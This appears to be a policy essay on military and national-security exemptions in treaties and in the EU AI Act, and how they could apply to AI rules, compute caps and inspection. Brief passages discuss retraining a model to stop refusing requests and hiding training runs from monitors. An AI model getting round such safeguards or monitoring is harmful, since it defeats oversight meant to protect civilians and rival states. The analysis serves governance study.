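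The Chicago Convention does not apply to state aircraft, which include those in military, customs and police service. Governments write their own rules for these aircraft and do not have to notify ICAO of them, but must have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft. They need another country's permission to fly state aircraft over its territory, so the exemption gives them freedom only at home and over the high seas.

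Due regard is hard to enforce. In December 2014, Sweden accused a Russian military aircraft of endangering a passenger flight by flying near it without a transponder signal, which air traffic controllers use to identify aircraft. Russia replied that its aircraft had stayed more than 70 kilometres from the airliner's route. Radar had tracked the flights, so the countries could argue about distances, but neither had to submit its military flying rules for review.

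### Who judges security in trade law?

The security exception in trade law lets a state act first and justify its action later. Under Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a state may take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The article limits such action to circumstances involving nuclear materials, military supplies, or war or another emergency in international relations.

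The dispute is over how much of the clause the words "which it considers" cover. The United States argues that they cover all of it, so a state alone decides whether the exception applies. The opposing view is that a state may judge what is necessary, but an outsider can check whether one of the listed circumstances exists, because otherwise the list would limit nothing. A government might stretch the exception, as Sweden did in 1975 when it restricted shoe imports on the grounds that it needed a domestic shoe industry in an emergency.

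The WTO first ruled on the question in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia said the panel had no power to review its security decision.

The panel rejected that argument but ruled for Russia. It decided for itself whether there was an emergency, which it defined to include armed conflict and a serious crisis between states. Russia could define its own essential security interests, but it had to do so in good faith, and its restrictions had to be plausibly connected to those interests. Russia had disclosed little about its reasons, but the panel could still decide the case because the conflict with Ukraine was publicly known.

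In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the United States in cases that China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye had brought over its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States had linked the tariffs to national security and pointed to excess steel production around the world. The panels found that the excess production was not an emergency in international relations.

The American government rejected the rulings, said the WTO had no authority to second-guess its security decisions, and kept the tariffs. In January 2023 it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. The appeals therefore left the rulings without legal force. In 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most imported steel to 50 per cent.

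A serious argument for the American position is that a government may be unable to prove a threat without revealing secret intelligence, and that trade specialists may be poorly qualified to judge it. American officials have suggested that a country harmed by a security measure could seek compensation without a ruling on whether the measure was justified. The state would still decide whether to use the exception, but it might have to give something up in return, as with the escape clauses in the previous section.

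Deadlock has opposite effects under the two treaties. If the parties to the Montreal Protocol had failed to agree on a critical use, the country requesting it would have had no exemption. When the WTO cannot complete a case, the challenged tariffs stay in place.

### What could work for military AI?

| Exemption | Who decides? | Must the state tell others? | Who can review it? | When does it end? |
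|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl bromide: critical uses | The parties together | Yes, before use, with reasons | TEAP and the parties | After the year it covers |
| Methyl bromide: quarantine and pre-shipment | Each state, within the treaty's definition | Yes, the yearly total | TEAP can study the use but not refuse it | No set end |
| Aviation: differences | Each state, except over the high seas | Yes | ICAO auditors | When the state removes the difference |
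| Aviation: state aircraft | The drafters exempted them; each state sets its own rules | No | No routine audit | No set end |
| Trade: security | The state first, then a panel if another member complains | As far as possible, but it may withhold security information | A panel, though an appeal can now block its ruling | No set end |

Annual expiry could be the easiest feature to carry over to military AI. A defence ministry could receive a one-year exemption for a stated number of systems, then have to reapply. Other states could check the dates and the number of exemptions granted without learning what the systems do. The ministry would also have to show progress towards a suitable test, as growers had to show progress towards a substitute.

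Prior approval by all the parties is less realistic. Governments let foreign experts review the case for fumigating strawberry plants, but they are very unlikely to ask a rival for permission to field a weapon. They might accept a small committee of allies, or of inspectors with security clearance. It could settle the timing and reporting without judging the military need, much as the IAEA is supposed to do under the naval reactor exception.

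Another kind of approval, modelled on aviation, would let allies control access to what they share. A state could use a system on its own networks that departs from the common standard, but it would have to declare the departure and get permission before connecting the system to an ally's system. For a few functions, such as keeping the record attached to each target on a shared list, the allies could prohibit all departures, just as states may not depart from the international rules of the air over the high seas.

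An AI agreement could borrow an approach from trade law and allow emergency exemptions only during an armed conflict, which outsiders can often confirm from public evidence. The approach would be much less useful for exemptions claimed because a test might expose a secret capability, since the evidence would itself be secret.

The technical review of methyl bromide also depended heavily on facts that governments could publish. When Canada defended its strawberry exemption, TEAP's committee argued that the province could allow another fumigant, citing a published survey that had found no trace of it in local groundwater. Scientists can also compare reported use with the amount of methyl bromide in the air. The decline in that amount has slowed or stopped since 2019, which gives them a reason to look for unreported emissions. Skipping a safety test on an AI system leaves no similar trace, and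 military secrecy would hide much of the other evidence.

Suppose State B asks each year to exempt its five military systems from the invented testing rule, and a suitable test becomes available for one more system each year. A class exemption would release State B from 25 tests over five years. If annual reviewers knew about each new test, they could exempt five systems in the first year, four in the second and so on, for a total of 15 exempted tests. If only State B's defence ministry knew whether the tests were suitable, it could ask to exempt all five systems every year, and the total could still be 25.

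## Can a military exemption for AI be kept apart from civilian use?

A military exemption is fairly easy to contain when it covers a single weapon, such as a missile's guidance software. It is harder to contain when it covers a general-purpose AI model, or a data centre that trains one, because an army and a bank can both use the same model or data centre.

The American plant nurseries in the previous section escaped international review because their government classed soil fumigation as quarantine. The European Union's AI Act tries to prevent similar manoeuvres with AI, and relies heavily on the word "exclusively" in its military exemption to do so.

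### What "exclusively" does in the EU AI Act

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, which Verfassungsblog quotes, excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone sells, deploys or uses them "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, regardless of the type of organisation, so even a private contractor can rely on it. An army can lose the exclusion if it uses a surveillance system for a humanitarian purpose, such as finding flood victims.

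The EU AI Act's *Recital 24*, an explanatory passage in the law's preamble, deals with systems that move between military and civilian use.

| What happens | Does the Act apply? | Who must ensure compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| A firm supplies a system only for defence, and the army uses it only for that | No | Nobody |
| The police later use the army's system | Yes, to the police use | The police, unless the system already complies |
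| A firm supplies one system for both defence and policing | Yes, though the army's own defence use stays excluded | The firm |
| The army adapts a civilian system for defence | Not to the army's use | The firm, for the civilian product only |

Suppose an army buys a face-recognition system to watch the fence of a base, then lends it to the police for a football match. Even a one-afternoon loan brings the system under the Act. The Act bans live face recognition by police in public places, with limited exceptions, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The police therefore could not scan the crowd live for pickpockets. If they wanted to search recorded footage instead, they might need documents on how the supplier built and tested the system. The supplier may have written these only in classified form, or not at all. Recital 24 does not require the army to tell a regulator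 about the loan.

The European Commission's original proposal excluded systems "developed or used exclusively" for military purposes. ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a critique of the draft by a legal group that supports civil society organisations, objected that nobody can determine in advance that a technology will serve only one purpose. The final wording partly answers this objection because a system's status now depends on each sale or use and can change. But the decision now has to be made when a system is reused, and the person making it may be a police chief with an urgent case.

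### National security or public security?

The football match was clearly a police matter. Counter-terrorism is harder to classify, because the AI Act excludes national security but covers public security, and EU law defines the two in similar terms.

In its 2020 La Quadrature du Net ruling, the EU's Court of Justice defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including from terrorism. Public security also covers threats to institutions, essential services and the survival of the population. The Court distinguished the two by the seriousness and nature of the threat. Verfassungsblog interprets this to mean that a threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable, while a threat to public security is general and permanent.

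An agency that searches a railway station's cameras for a known bomber is probably protecting national security. If it then leaves the same software running for six months in case another bomber appears, it is probably doing public security work, and the Act applies. The software's supplier could not have known when the use would change.

The Court also held that the national security exception covers only what governments do themselves. Once a government imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law covers, EU law applies. But the AI Act excludes national security uses "regardless of the type of entity" involved. According to Verfassungsblog, this arguably contradicts the Court's case law, which ranks above the Act, so a future ruling could narrow the exclusion. Until then, the Commission and national authorities will interpret the exclusion, perhaps differently in each country.

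EU data protection law already follows the Court's narrower rule, so an intelligence agency that uses exempt AI to analyse a phone company's customer records must still comply with that law.

### One model for two markets

The developer of a general-purpose model determines much of what the model can do before anyone decides how to use it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that every system built on a model inherits the capabilities the model gained in training. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the gap between civilian and military AI as unusually small. Its examples of military systems include Defense Llama, an American tool for command and targeting, and the Chinese army's ChatBIT.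 Both are based on Llama, a family of models that Meta released for the public to download.

In these examples, AI moved from civilian to military use. Whether civilian rules still apply after such a move depends on what they regulate. A ban on scanning faces in the street has no effect inside an exempt army, but a limit on what a model can do applies before the army receives it. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the EU, and found that prohibitions address what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what it can do. Most of these prohibitions would therefore not apply wherever an exemption covered the user's purpose.

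Schwab and colleagues also describe a disagreement about whether developers will follow different rules in different markets. One view is that they easily can, because they can sell the same trained model everywhere and change only the risk assessments and other documents. The other view is that making a separate version for each market costs too much, because the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself.

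Both views could be right about different duties. A developer can leave a risk report out of a military sale with almost no effort. Training a model to stop refusing certain requests takes more work and creates a second version that somebody has to keep out of civilian use. If that version leaked, or became the basis for a police product, civilians would face the risks of a model built without the civilian safeguards.

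### Relabelling a purpose

A supplier or agency could also relabel the same system as a national security tool. ECNL gives the example of Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. ECNL says Pegasus was nominally for national security alone, but that agencies allegedly also used it for law enforcement and that its abuse led to human rights violations around the world. ECNL feared that governments could "recycle" AI systems banned for the police in the same way. The Pegasus case is good evidence that agencies stretch the national security label, but it predates the AI Act and does not show how often they will do so under the Act.

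The Commission has tried to limit the practice. In its guidelines on prohibited AI, it stresses that the exclusions are narrow, eucrim reports. According to Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act*, the guidelines place the EU's police agency, Europol, and its border agency, Frontex, within the Act. This settles whether the Act applies to those two EU bodies, but national police forces often work much more closely with intelligence services.

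Suppliers also have a commercial reason not to relabel their systems as national security products. A system built only for national security is unlikely to be profitable, according to Verfassungsblog, because the supplier would have to give up police and commercial customers or build a second version for them. This might not deter a supplier with one very large government customer.

### Training at an exempt site

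An exempt data centre could do work that a rule limits everywhere else. For example, states might ban the use of more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, but exempt military sites. In current law, this figure is usually the threshold where duties start, as in California's SB 53, rather than a cap. But caps on training compute have been seriously proposed, including in Finke's draft treaty.

Suppose State B's exempt site has 20,000 chips, each performing 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is about what an Nvidia H100 achieves at 40% of its top speed. Together the chips perform 8×10¹⁸ operations per second and reach the cap of 10²⁶ operations in 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. In a year, the site could use two and a half times the cap on one model.

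| Chips at the exempt site | Days to reach 10²⁵ operations | Days to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 58 | 579 |
| 20,000 | 14 | 145 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 29 |

The exempt site could do only part of a model's training. A civilian laboratory could stop at 9×10²⁵ operations, just under the cap, and pass the model to the exempt site for another 2×10²⁵, which would take 29 days. The model would then be 10% over the cap, although neither site had exceeded it alone. To prevent this, the cap would have to cover all the operations used to train a model, wherever they took place. A rule like Recital 24 could bring the model back into scope if it returned to civilian use, but by then the training would be complete.

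The cap might also be too high to matter much. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic has recommended since June that regulation of large developers start at 10²⁵ operations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the higher threshold alone could miss capable models.

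An exemption from a cap of 10²⁶ gives an army less of an advantage than one would expect from the arithmetic, because civilian laboratories can build very capable models within the cap. Lowering the cap to 10²⁵ would restrict civilian developers more but make the exemption more valuable, and a site with only 5,000 chips could exceed the new limit in two months.

Kaplan's figures also worry people who want agreements that rely on monitoring large data centres. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter concludes that covert projects are easier than planners assumed, so a pause in AI development could not last as long. Another replies that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that the answer depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities need. These are informal comments, but a drafter would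 have to find out that amount before choosing a cap.

A cap based on pretraining loss could have a similar gap. This loss measures how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to reason and carry out tasks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on it, but Kaplan objects that the later training can add a great deal of capability without changing the loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a capability index. An exempt site could therefore make a compliant model much more capable without crossing the loss limit.

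### What rivals may assume

State A may know roughly how many chips State B's exempt site has, but not what State B uses them for. Over a year, the 20,000 chips could run only supply software, or they could train a model at 2.5 times the cap. A cautious defence planner in State A will prepare for the second possibility, perhaps by exempting one of State A's own sites.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the same incentive for AI weapons. They argue that policymakers who lack good information may overestimate what the weapons can do, because they fear investing too little. They infer this from incentives and don't measure how often governments overestimate their rivals. Still, a secret exemption would not correct the mistake.

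Such a mistake could also lead to an attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI. If State A adopted that policy, it might sabotage a site used only to plan deliveries.

### Why the separation may hold

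Armies have their own reasons to keep military AI away from civilians. A model trained on secret data is usually classified too, and stays on a network with no connection to the public internet. Officials would be unlikely to lend it to the police for events such as football matches. Defence ministries also buy through separate contracts, which can forbid a supplier to sell the military version to anyone else. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed how much both sides care about such terms.

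An exempt army still has to follow the law of armed conflict and its own ministry's rules, such as the Pentagon's requirement to test autonomous weapons. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act calls international law the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. This is reasonable, because a civilian product test cannot establish whether an attack would kill too many bystanders.

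These barriers work best for finished weapons and secret data. The law of armed conflict limits attacks but barely addresses how much computing a state may use to train a model. A classified network might keep a dangerous model away from the public, but it would also hide the training run from other states.

### How civilian rules reach armies anyway

The boundary leaks in the other direction too. Cheverton (2025), in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, a report for the Atlantic Council, compared AI rules in the United States, China, the EU, Britain and Singapore, along with international initiatives. Few of the rules apply directly to defence, and the most wide-ranging ones exempt it. But Cheverton calls the boundaries of these exemptions "porous" at best, and warns that civilian rules could affect armies in three ways:

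- They can change what is on the market. If rules on general-purpose models lead developers to drop a capability, armies may not be able to buy it.
- Courts can interpret them in ways that affect armies outside combat, for example in disputes over contracts or liability.
- They can add costs or risks. Limits on police AI could shrink the market for surveillance tools that intelligence agencies also use, and a public register of models could help an enemy study the one beneath a military system.

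Cheverton treats these effects mainly as a problem for defence, and advises officials to take part in debates on civilian rules. PrimerAI, an AI company that works with the military, sponsored Cheverton's report. But some of these effects are useful for safety. If a developer has to test a general-purpose model before selling it to hospitals, an exempt army that buys the model also benefits from the tests. Cheverton partly agrees, recommending that defence standards follow civilian ones as far as possible to save money and make systems easier to connect.

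This kind of leakage protects an army only from faults in the model it buys. If the army retrains the model or connects it to a weapon, the earlier test results may no longer be reliable.

### What could a state disclose?

A state can reveal much about an exemption without revealing what its systems can do. The first step is to disclose that the exemption exists, which the Council of Europe's AI convention does not require when the exemption is for national security.

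| What State B discloses | What other states learn | What it might give away |
|---|---|---|
| The exemption, its legal basis and its end date | That State B's compliance reports are incomplete | Very little |
| The number of exempt systems | How much the reports leave out | A sudden rise could point to a new programme |
| The number of chips at the exempt site | The most it could train in a year | State B's potential, but not its projects |
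| An inspector's finding that no training run exceeded the cap | Whether the site followed the common limit | That State B has no larger model |
| An inspector's finding that every system in use passed a safety test | That exempt systems met a minimum | Little, if the finding covers all of them together |

The last step has to be a joint finding on all the systems because separate results could help an enemy. If State B announced that four of its five systems had passed, an enemy would know that the fifth was weak or untested. An inspector who found a weak system could withhold the joint finding until State B had repaired the system or taken it out of use.

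The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), excludes products that firms develop or modify "exclusively" for national security or defence. More narrowly, its obligations do not require anyone to supply information if disclosure would harm a state's essential security interests. An AI standard could include only the narrower protection, so that a defence ministry would still have to test its systems but could keep the detailed results secret.

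A cleared inspector could publish conclusions about an exempt military site while keeping most of the evidence private. The evaluation group METR did this for a company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after examining internal information on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. This approach has a weakness, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot check which one is right.

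Arms inspectors have sometimes had a better way to tell banned weapons from permitted ones. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, with little disruption to the missile force. Fujimoto and Benz note that no equivalent measurement can reveal a harmful AI system before it causes harm, because methods for examining the inside of a model are not yet reliable enough to convince all experts.

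Computing time is easier to measure than a model's behaviour. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every computing job, publish the share used for each kind of work and let auditors check the records. They estimate that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. If an inspector achieved the same accuracy at the exempt site with 20,000 chips, 6% of the site's capacity would be about 1.5×10²⁵ operations over a year. The inspector could rule out a secret training run that broke a cap of 10²⁶ operations, but not one that broke a cap of 10²⁵.

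The inspector would also need wide access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. A defence ministry is unlikely to offer a rival's inspector as much. A state can also turn inspectors away, as American law lets the president do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. State B would probably prefer one of its own cleared officials, whom State A would have little reason to believe. State A would more readily believe an inspector from a third country that both states trust, but State B would have to share some of its secrets with that country.
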